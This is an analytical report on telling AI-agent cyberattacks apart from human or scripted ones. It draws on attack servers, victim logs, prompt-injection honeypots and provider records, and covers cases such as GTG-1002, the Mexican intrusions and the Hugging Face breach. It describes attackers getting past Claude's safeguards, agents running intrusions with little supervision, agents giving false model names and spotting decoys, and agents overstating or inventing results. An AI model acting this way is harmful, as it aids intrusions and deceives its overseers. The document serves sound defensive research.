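The investigations that recovered an attacker's files mostly depended on an open folder, so they share the bias towards careless attackers. It is less obvious whether this makes AI look more important than it is or less. Let p be the true share of attack servers on which agents run the attacks, a the chance that investigators get to read such a server, and b the chance that they get to read one without agents. Then

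share seen = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If p is 30%, a is 5% and b is 1%, agents would appear on 68% of the servers that investigators read, more than twice the true share. If the chances a and b were swapped, agents would appear on only about 8%.

The error could go in either direction. Coding agents save their conversations automatically, and a beginner who depends on one may not know how to block public access to a folder, which would raise *a*. Skilled groups that have built their own agent harness have good reason to hide it, which would lower *a*. The first effect was probably stronger in the autumn of 2026, because investigators in Japan were looking specifically for AI tools.

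Investigators may lack important files even when they can read a server freely. CrowdStrike found the South Korean session histories only because a document on one machine contained the address of another. Without that address, the published account might have included ARTEX but no conversations, and readers could easily have pictured a more autonomous attack than the one that took place. If the missing file is an agent's log, its absence can instead hide AI's role.

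Planted files are a less likely problem, and none of these investigations has reported any. They would cast more doubt on the attacker's identity than on AI's role. An attacker can leave a false name or a few lines in another language in a minute, and doing so may send the police to the wrong country. Faking an agent's part in an attack would bring less benefit and take more work, because the attacker would have to invent long sessions whose times and results matched the victims' own logs. A false report on a target that nobody attacked would be easier to make, which is another reason to check the 19 reports in case A against records from the organisations they describe.

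Outsiders can rarely make such checks. The files may contain stolen personal data, working attack tools and the names of companies that haven't announced a breach, so a security company has good reasons not to publish them. Readers usually get only a summary and a few selected details. Trend Micro could match SHADOW-AETHER-040 to a campaign in the press because a later report by others included technical traces of the same attacker. The match doesn't show that either account is right about how much of the campaign the person directed.

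A company could let a second team read the files in confidence and classify the steps and decisions without knowing the first team's label. JPCERT/CC would be an obvious choice for the Japanese servers, since it already works with foreign security firms on the same kind of evidence. If the two teams disagreed about case A, readers would learn how much the "AI-driven" label depends on who applies it.

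## What the target can see: victims' logs and decoy servers

Few victims see the server that an attack came from, but they have logs of what reached their own systems. A web server usually records the time of each request, the sender's address, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. Cloud services keep fuller records, including which account made each call. These logs don't show what was happening at the attacker's end, so investigators have to infer it from the order, timing and content of the requests.

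Defenders have little research to guide them. In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on detecting attacking agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge of how such agents behaved was "almost entirely lacking".

### Signs that an agent might leave

The table lists signs that an investigator might attribute to an agent, and whether something else would leave them too.

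| Sign in the logs | A fast script | A team of people | A person copying from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of requests a minute | Yes | Only with scripts | Only if the chatbot wrote a script |
| Quick bursts with irregular pauses | Yes, with random delays | Yes, with scripts | Yes, but with longer pauses |
| Work around the clock | Yes | Yes, in shifts | Not for long |
| Commands that adapt to error messages | Only to errors its author foresaw | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly |
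| Invented names or accounts | Only if its author put them in | Rarely | Yes |
| Many targets handled alike | Yes | Yes, with a checklist | Yes, if the person reuses the same answers |

Every sign of an AI agent has at least one other explanation, and speed has several. The security company LimaCharlie expects an agent to work faster than a person and slower than a script, with irregular pauses while the model decides what to do. This is plausible, but the company gives no measurements, and a slow server can cause the same pauses. Round-the-clock activity is also weak evidence, and its absence doesn't rule out an agent, because the agent may be waiting for approval.

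Speed combined with understanding is much better evidence of AI. Suppose a server returns an unusual error, and four seconds later the attacker sends a corrected request with a field name that appears only in that error message. This could be luck once. But if it happens 200 times in a night, with a different error each time, a script is unlikely to have understood the messages, and a person couldn't have kept up, even by pasting them into a chatbot. Many victims can't check for this, however, because ordinary web logs record that an error occurred but not the text that the attacker received.

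An attacker's failure to adapt is weak evidence that it is a script. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007), which distinguished people from programs partly by their typing mistakes, found that human intruders gave up when a download failed, then came back hours or days later and tried the same command. AI agents can also fail to adapt. *AEGIS* (2026), which compared AI attack tools with expert judgement of what a skilled person would do, describes an agent that broke in again each time it lost its connection, although it could have set up a more stable one.

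The last row of the table is the most relevant to the attacks on Japan. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that conventional automation runs the same playbook on every machine, while an agent can adapt at each step. If so, identical treatment of many targets would suggest a script rather than an agent. The 19 uniform reports in case A don't settle whether the attacks were identical, because a platform can put very different attacks into one template. The 19 organisations' own logs would be more useful. If the attacker took a different route at each, depending on what that organisation's systems returned, the "AI-driven" label would have much better support. But each organisation can see only its own part of the attacks, so somebody would have to collect and compare the logs.

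### Eight minutes to administrator rights

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts from the victim's side. Their company, Sysdig, observed the attack on an Amazon cloud account on 28 November 2025. The attacker began with working credentials from a storage folder that the victim had left open to the public. These credentials let the attacker view much of the account but change little of it.

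The attacker spent about six minutes surveying the account and trying roles with names like "admin". At minute eight, they replaced the code of an existing program that ran with administrator rights, so that it would issue new keys for an administrator. This took three versions: the first targeted a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator, and a later one succeeded. By minute 11 the attacker had used the new keys to create another administrator account. The widely repeated figure of eight minutes may therefore be slightly low, but eleven would also be fast.

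Between minutes 58 and 111, the attacker ran AI models 13 times at the victim's expense and copied data from several services. The attacker also started a powerful server for AI work, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down five minutes later for reasons Sysdig couldn't determine. The attack ended after almost two hours, when the attacker lost access. Sysdig counts 19 compromised identities, made up of five user accounts and 14 separate sessions under six roles. Counting each role once, instead of each session, would give 11.

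Brucato and Clark conclude that the attacker used language models throughout, including to "make real-time decisions". They give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

They think a model wrote the replacement code because it had comments, handled errors thoroughly and appeared so quickly. However, the logs show when the attacker uploaded the code, not when someone wrote it. The method was already documented, so an attacker could have prepared nearly all of the code in advance and then filled in the name of the user to take over. The comments were in Serbian, which Sysdig takes as a likely sign of the attacker's origin. Serbian comments are as consistent with a Serbian-speaking programmer as with a model answering a Serbian-speaking user.

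The attacker also tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim, including 123456789012 and the same digits in reverse. Brucato and Clark compare this to hallucinations, which are details that a model invents. But Amazon's documentation uses 123456789012 as an example account number, so a person who carelessly copied from it, or a script with an unfilled placeholder, could have made the same request.

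A later script is harder to explain without AI. It tried to download training software from an address under Anthropic's name, where no such software existed, and a comment beside that line included the words "if exists". A person would be unlikely to make up an address and then note that it might not exist, while models do this fairly often. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but the script was for setting up the rented server, so it has little bearing on who planned the break-in.

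One session was named "claude-session". Claude may have chosen this name for its own work. The name could equally describe what the attacker wanted, because the attacker used the stolen access to run several Claude models and planned to create a user called "claude-bedrock-access" (Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models). Other sessions had names like "explore" and "pwned", which any hacker might choose.

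The three versions of the replacement code are the best evidence of real-time decisions. Somebody or something saw that adminGH was the wrong user and quickly changed the target. If only the name changed, a person could have done it in seconds. If more changed, a model rewriting the whole program in response to the result would be a better explanation, but Brucato and Clark publish only the final version. Their timeline lists nothing between minutes 11 and 58. An agent working alone would have little reason to stop for 47 minutes just after getting administrator rights, though the timeline may leave out minor activity.

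AI very probably wrote some of the code, and may well have advised the attacker during the break-in. The evidence that it chose the steps is weak, and nothing published shows that it worked unsupervised. Sysdig's headline term, "AI-assisted", is fair. Sysdig could have tested the stronger claim by publishing the time between each failed request and the next, and what changed between them.

Sysdig expects models to invent fewer details as they improve, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this is already happening. Within a year or two, an account like this one might lack two of its main grounds.

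### A victim's inference that turned out to be right

Victims who attribute an attack to an AI agent rarely learn whether they were right, but Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed an intrusion into the company's systems to an autonomous AI agent that had run it "end to end". Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

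According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, Hugging Face's attacker left more than 17,000 logged events, collected credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face thought the attacker's software looked like a harness for security research. A later analysis, reported in Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly three a minute, day and night. A script could keep up that rate more easily than a person, but would have more trouble finding its way through unfamiliar systems.

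Hugging Face, the victim, could see only part of the intrusion. The later analysis found that an agent had been inside for about two and a half days before the main attack. Hugging Face also couldn't name the models in its first disclosure. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. Hugging Face could hardly have recognised the research model, since nobody outside OpenAI had used it.

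GMO's inference from forensic logs, made before it found ARTEX, also appears to have been correct. But two correct inferences aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and a company that wrongly blamed an agent might never discover its mistake.

### Decoys that test for language

To measure error rates, researchers need more control than a real break-in allows. They can get it by running a decoy server, or honeypot, a fake target set up to attract and study attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its owner can treat every visitor as a suspect and run tests on them.

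A decoy can test whether a visitor understands language by displaying a request in plain language where an attacker will see it. A conventional attack program won't respond to the request, but a person or a language model may follow it. To tell those two apart, the decoy measures how quickly the answer arrives, since a person needs several seconds to read, think and type. This technique is called prompt injection, which means planting text to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Attackers more often use it against other people's AI systems.

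Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built an early decoy of this kind for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They modified a standard decoy for SSH, a common way to log in to a remote machine and run commands. They placed requests in the welcome message, the output of common commands, and files. A visitor that complied was then asked to reveal its original instructions. To attract attackers, they used ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them sensitive-looking domain names.

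In laboratory tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, but so did most of the ordinary attack programs that visited the decoy. The method therefore depends on a visitor passing both the speed test, which scripts can also pass, and the language test, which people can also pass.

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests, though it didn't reveal its instructions. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had happened to comply. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, only three of which had passed both tests. The figure of 14 counts attempts rather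 than attackers. The attempts came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of them.

These counts are now mainly of historical interest. They came from one kind of service and would have missed any agent that ignored the request. A person taking advice from a chatbot would probably pass the language test but fail the speed test, so an attacker like the one in case B could have been among the 14 potential agents but not among the three that passed both tests. A model that reasons at length before answering might now fail the speed test too, because it could be slower than a person.

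### What decoys found in 2026

Newer models treat requests like Palisade's as suspicious. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five models attack a decoy containing a prompt injection that asked for the model's name. In 30 runs, none gave its own name. The agents recognised the trick in every run, and some told their operator that the machine was a trap. They sometimes responded with an empty message or a false name, so a planted request can still reveal that something has read it.

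Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made the question part of a task. One of their decoys poses as a system that holds access keys for electricity substations. To get the keys, a visitor must state which model it runs on and write short work documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. The decoy obtained the model's own name in 14 of 15 runs.

Agents often give false names first. In the main experiments, 32% of runs included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model, and a Grok 4.6 agent gave 41 different names in a single run. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ignored names that agents commonly give falsely and took the first plausible name that was left. If there was none, they compared the visitor's writing with samples from known models. The combined method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Comparing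 writing alone identified the right model about half the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

Another decoy tried to identify the agent harness by how it handled requests, for instance by how long it waited for a deliberately delayed answer. The decoy was right in 92% of runs, but it had only four harnesses to choose from, and CyberStrikeAI was not among them.

An attacker who knows the method can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, but the method still identified the right model from their writing in 77%. A small deployment of decoys on the internet has since caught real attackers, including DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Similar decoys in Japan might show which models attackers are using there. TrendAI couldn't establish this for its three cases.

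However, the 90% figure is for telling one agent from another. Pasquini and colleagues tested only agents, so their experiment doesn't show how often the decoys would mistake a person or a script for an agent. They might well make that mistake if a person had a chatbot write the documents, because the documents would have the chatbot's style. The harness test seems less prone to this error because it measures the software that sends the requests.

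Other sightings are less certain. A post on daily.dev describes a decoy website that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a visitor that changed tools and strategy and found fake credentials in hidden comments. The visitor may have been an agent, but a person could also send a request about every 20 seconds, especially with a chatbot's help.

It is also unclear whether decoys record a representative sample of attackers. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security company Horizon3.ai's presentation of its study of 21 models, reports that AI attackers fell for deception more often than people did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) puts the human rate in that study at about 37%. This difference would lead decoy counts to overstate the share of attackers that are AI agents. But an operator can also teach an agent to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report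 that the agent in *Rouxii* (2026) identified decoys in 97% of cases when given a list of clues to look for, compared with 19% without it. If careful attackers do this, decoys will mostly catch the careless ones, much as searches for open folders do.

### Known people against known agents

In the ideal experiment, people and AI agents would attack the same targets, and analysts would examine the logs without being told which were which. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with error rates, but several have come close.

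In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded people and seven AI browsing agents booking flights, shopping and using a forum on a specially built website. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) also reports detecting 100% of agent sessions, but its human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, so its classifier may partly have learned to tell the two data sources apart.

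These good results depend on agents making no effort to hide. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested Wang's classifier on 18 set-ups, with 30 sessions each. With default mouse and keyboard input, the classifier never labelled an agent as human. When the agents used software that imitates human input, which any attacker could do, the average probability it gave to "human" rose to between 89% and 100% in several set-ups. The imitation didn't have to be very good, because the classifier ignored details such as cursor speed.

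None of these visitors was attacking anything, and most attacks leave no mouse movements to study, and often no typing either. In *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran eleven SSH decoys for fifteen days and recorded 177,622 sessions in which the visitor logged in. In 99.23% of them, the visitor sent commands without opening the kind of session a person types in. Signs like misspellings and pauses between keystrokes could therefore help with fewer than 1,400 sessions.

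In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second overall, with nine valid findings. The agents were more systematic than the people and worked on several targets at once, but they raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical programs. The study had the participants needed to test whether anyone could tell agents from people in the network's logs, but its purpose was to compare their performance.

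Even with a blind test added, 17 participants would be too few to measure the error rate precisely. If analysts identified all 17 correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence, because analysts with that error rate would get all 17 right about 5% of the time (0.84^17 ≈ 0.05).

### When most alarms are false

A small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if agents are rare. Take a decoy with 8 million sessions, eight of them by agents, and a test that catches all eight and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. These are round numbers, close to Palisade's for the sessions but invented for the test. Then

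false alarms = 7,999,992 / 10,000 ≈ 800

share of flags that are right = 8 / (8 + 800) ≈ 1%

The test is very good by most standards, since a flag multiplies the odds of an agent by 10,000. But those odds start at about one to a million, so a flag raises them only to about one to a hundred.

The same test becomes far more useful as agents become common.

| Agents among 8 million sessions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
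|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one in a million) | 8 | 800 | 1% |
| 800 (one in 10,000) | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| 80,000 (one in 100) | 80,000 | 792 | 99% |
| 800,000 (one in 10) | 800,000 | 720 | 99.9% |

Most signs in a victim's logs are probably less reliable than this test. Suppose an analyst flags every visitor that is fast and works all night, and that this catches every agent but also 5% of everything else. If agents account for one in 100 sessions, the analyst gets 80,000 correct flags and 396,000 false alarms, so about 17% of the flags are right. Agents would have to make up nearly 5% of sessions before half the flags were right.

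Palisade's language test flagged only eight of about 8 million interactions, so even if every flag was wrong, its false alarm rate was about one in a million, far below one in 10,000. Even that rate would be a problem when real agents were so rare, as the visitor who took ten seconds between commands suggests.

Rare agents are also hard to count because the false-alarm rate is never known exactly. If the rate in the example were one in 9,900 instead of one in 10,000, there would be about eight more false alarms, which is also the number of agents.

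A company investigating a break-in in Japan in October 2026 had more reason to suspect an AI agent than Palisade had for a random session on its decoy in 2024. The company was examining a known attack, and other investigators had by then found agent tools on attackers' servers. Suppose an agent is 20 times as likely as anything else to send a quick, varied burst of requests. An analyst who started at even odds should then be about 95% confident that an agent sent the burst. For a random session on Palisade's decoy, the same burst would put the odds of an agent at only about one to 50,000.

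The starting odds therefore matter as much as the signs, and analysts must get them elsewhere. JPCERT/CC's count of servers with AI tools is a reasonable source, despite its uncertainties, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of victims' logs. Other companies' announcements are a worse source, because if each company is more willing to blame an agent after others have done so from similar logs, a few early mistakes could make them all more confident without any new evidence.

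## What AI companies' own records show

A victim's logs show what an attacker did, but rarely who or what decided to do it. If the attacker used a commercial model, the company that runs it may have records that show this.

An agent such as Claude Code runs on the attacker's machine, while the model usually runs on the provider's servers. Before each step, the agent software sends the provider the conversation so far, including the person's instructions and the results of earlier commands. The model replies with text or a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a command. The provider can therefore see the prompts, replies, tool calls and much of the tools' output, and when each arrived.

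AI companies' records are the most direct evidence of decision share, the fraction of important choices that AI made. They can show whether an idea first appeared in a person's message or in the model's reply, and whether the person accepted, changed or rejected it. The timing of messages can also show whether a person was reviewing the model's proposals. If the model proposes a break-in and nothing happens for nine minutes, someone was probably reading the proposal, but an answer within a tenth of a second is too fast for a person to have read it.

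The evidence is less clear when a person uses the model through a harness. The harness generates many prompts itself, and these can reach the provider in the same form as messages the person typed. The provider's investigators then have to tell them apart by wording and timing.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known account based on such records is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

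The attackers got around Claude's safeguards and ran it inside a framework they had built. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the work among several instances of Claude Code, which mostly used ordinary open-source security tools.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Very little |
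| Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, wrote attack code and tested it | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote structured files throughout | None reported |

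An agent kept orderly files while people supervised it, as in the Mexican campaign, so the 19 uniform reports in case A don't rule out human supervision.

### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It says it based the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but it doesn't disclose how it calculated the percentages or what it counted, which could be requests, commands, tasks or hours. The two figures add up to 100%, but "tactical work" sounds narrower than "total effort". In the shorter web version, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic makes the broader claim that AI performed 80% to 90% of "the campaign".

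Two examples in the full report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, and the operator for two to ten minutes. If the short reviews went with the short jobs, the operator's share of the time was between

2 / (60 + 2) ≈ 3% and 10 / (240 + 10) = 4%

In the other example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and the operator spent five to twenty minutes, so the operator's share of the time was 4% to 5%. Both results are well below 10% to 20%. Either Anthropic measured something other than time, or it included work outside these examples, such as choosing targets.

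Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. Including this work in an estimate would give people a larger share. Klein also thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This describes the labour saved but doesn't establish whether the same break-ins would have succeeded without AI.

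The most useful figure for decision share is in the web version, which puts human intervention at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. Claude also chose which weaknesses to pursue and which data looked valuable, so AI's decision share depends on which choices count as consequential. If only the human decision points count, it is zero. If an investigator counts five choices by Claude and five by the operators, it is 50%, with an action share (AI's fraction of the individual steps) of perhaps 85%. Anthropic hasn't published a list of choices that would let anyone calculate decision share properly.

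The operators look like level 4 users on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed. A level 4 user's approval can be a formality. Anthropic could probably count how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals and publish the number without helping other attackers.

Anthropic also argues that the pace of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The web version originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) No person types that fast, so software was certainly sending the requests. But at three requests per second, 5,000 requests take 28 minutes, and a person could have closely supervised the operation before and after a burst of that length.

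The working hours are better evidence of supervision. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Anthropic used this schedule as a clue to the attackers' nationality, but it also suggests that the AI agents needed people to supervise them, since they could otherwise have carried on overnight.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how.

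### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Security researchers quickly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as internet addresses and file signatures) that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added in CyberScoop's article that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing products. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Murray also found it suspicious that Claude seemed to work more reliably for the attackers than it usually does for other people, though the attackers' low success rate suggests it may not have.

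Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. LeCun worked for a competitor, so both he and Anthropic may have been acting out of self-interest. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up".

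Anthropic seems very unlikely to have invented its account, because it says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. The more serious problem is that Anthropic alone holds the full records, was describing its own product, and published no outside check of its account of how much of the work Claude did and how much the operators did. A company that sells AI benefits from a story in which its model does the work of ten hackers, particularly when it goes on to recommend AI for defence, but not from revealing that spies got past its safeguards or that its model misled them about the results. Self-interest probably affected Anthropic's choice of words, such as "proves", more than the basic facts.

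Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of the complaint, though not for organisations outside those agreements. It does little to establish how autonomously Claude acted, because an internet address can help a victim discover that GTG-1002 was in its network but can't show whether a person or Claude chose to enter it.

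Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for information that would be more useful on this point: which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic should be able to answer all three questions at least partly from its logs.

### Mexico: attackers' conversations and providers' statements

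In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security described an attack on Mexican government bodies that appears to be the campaign Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. Gambit had found the attacker's copy of conversations with Claude among publicly accessible files, and Anthropic should have had its own record of them. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, banned the accounts and confirmed that the attacker had circumvented Claude's safeguards. Two companies with separate access to the evidence therefore agree on the basic story, which is a better check than anyone has published for GTG-1002.

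Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the victims Gambit named: the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data over about a month, and that Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. Claude also wrote thousands of reports with instructions for the operator on which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use.

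The attacker's decisions in those reports are harder to classify than GTG-1002's. The GTG-1002 operators chose their own targets, but the attacker in Mexico asked Claude where else to find government identities. Gambit thinks some of the break-ins may have been opportunistic. An investigator who looked only at which human approved each target would miss that some of the ideas came from the model.

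The intrusion at the water utility is the clearest example. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from it, mostly attack scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had asked for a general survey of the utility's office network and had shown no earlier interest in its industrial equipment. Claude identified a server connected to that equipment, judged it a valuable target and looked for a way in. Its attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Claude's choice of that target should count towards AI's decision share, even if the attacker could have stopped the attempt.

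The electoral institute and Jalisco's government deny being breached, and Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit had an interest in attracting attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. The evidence is better for the water utility, where Dragos concluded that the attacker had significantly compromised the office network. However, Dragos was helping with Gambit's investigation, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

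Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had helped the attacker. OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and that its tools had refused to comply. But Gambit says ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, and Dragos found that GPT models had processed stolen data and written up the results in Spanish. OpenAI may have been referring only to the requests it had identified as violations. Outsiders can't tell without the logs, or at least a count of refused and answered requests, so a provider's statement about its records is much weaker evidence than the records themselves.

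In the May 2026 commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Sasaki discusses both campaigns and argues that the most important change comes after the attacker gets in. Attackers automated scanning and entry long ago, because thousands of organisations own the same devices. Internal networks differ between organisations, so exploring them has required experienced people. If Sasaki is right, a single percentage for the whole attack doesn't show whether AI did the work that used to require those people, since it could do 90% of the steps by taking over work that scripts already did. In case A, the published evidence is strongest for scanning and entry.

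### Provider reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes the degree of human involvement in words, without a percentage for each case, and the cases range widely:

- Some attackers used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant for writing malware and phishing tools.
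- A Russian espionage group had Claude run commands on victims' networks, but a person made each targeting decision.
- Criminals and a political activist ran groups of agents against several victims at once, for hours or days with little supervision.
- A Chinese-speaking group had 13 agents that collected public material on a schedule, with no person involved in each run.

One attacker can appear at more than one level. The Russian group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied data without anyone's involvement. A single label for a whole campaign, such as "AI-driven", can therefore cover parts that worked very differently.

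Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, especially in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the work. It also found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. This fits the distinction between autonomy and harm, but the cases can't show how common each level of human control is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones.

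A larger study by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers summarised each account's activity and extracted the attack techniques from the summaries. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives the total as 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests at its peak, so these "actions" are evidently not individual commands and are unsuitable for calculating an action share. Anthropic notes that it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. This probably over-represents attackers who used Claude heavily.

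### What providers can't see

An AI company can see only what attackers do through its own model. In an invented example, an attack has 1,000 steps. One company's model carries out 500, a rival's model 300, and a person typing directly into a terminal 200. AI's action share is 80%, but the first company's log contains only its own model's 500 steps, so AI appears to have done everything. Adding the rival's log brings the total to 800 steps but still leaves out the person's 200. To find those, an investigator needs the attack server or the victims' logs. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only Claude usage in the GTG-1002 campaign, and it doesn't explain how it estimated the work that the operators did elsewhere.

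An attacker's server can sometimes provide information missing from AI companies' own records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers who had targeted Mexican organisations were running NextChat, a chat program that can connect to several companies' models, and had left it and their prompt history exposed. Such a history can show a person moving from one model to another, while each provider would see only a conversation that stopped or started abruptly.

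The name on an account can also be misleading. The activist in Anthropic's September cases worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so investigators would have to separate the malicious requests from those of the keys' legitimate owners before counting anything. Another group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought it would have had the wrong model name in their settings, and Anthropic would have had no record of the attack.

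Providers' records also leave out attackers they don't detect. In the GTG-1002 case, sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. Someone who asks three innocent-looking questions a week is much less likely to attract attention, so published cases probably overrepresent heavy, autonomous use.

When an attacker runs a model on their own hardware, no provider has a record of its use. If the attacker installs an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's developer still receives no record, and the company renting out the server may know only that it was in use. Sasaki warns that attackers or the states behind them could develop their own AI services, which is one reason safeguards at today's providers won't be enough. Those services might keep detailed logs, but investigators would be unlikely to see them.

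### What provider logs could add to the Japanese cases

TrendAI couldn't name the models, so it isn't clear which company, if any, has the relevant logs. An account name or access key on one of the servers would be the easiest way to find out. Without one, TrendAI could give likely providers the server's internet address, the dates and some distinctive text from the files, and ask them to search their logs in confidence. This would work only if the provider had kept the logs and was willing to help.

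In case B, the logs could show whether the attacker or the model first suggested looking for AI workflow platforms, and which of them proposed taking the land records. If the attacker succeeded in using a victim organisation's inference service, that organisation may have the prompts in its own logs.

Case C is harder because the attack server may hold nothing that links it to the attacker's account with an AI provider. A provider that found the account could reveal any advice that left no trace on the server, but a failed search at one company wouldn't rule out an account at another.

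Case A would benefit most from a provider's records. CyberStrikeAI sends a request to a model whenever an agent needs to choose a step, and the request would normally include that agent's instructions. A provider could count how many of the 44 agents took part, find the first instruction that mentioned Japan, and check whether the agents went beyond testing weaknesses to theft. Approvals would be harder to identify, because the provider might see a click inside CyberStrikeAI only as a delay before the next result. If the operator was running an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider would have these records. The database that CyberStrikeAI keeps on the attack server would be the best remaining record of what the operator asked for and what the agents chose.
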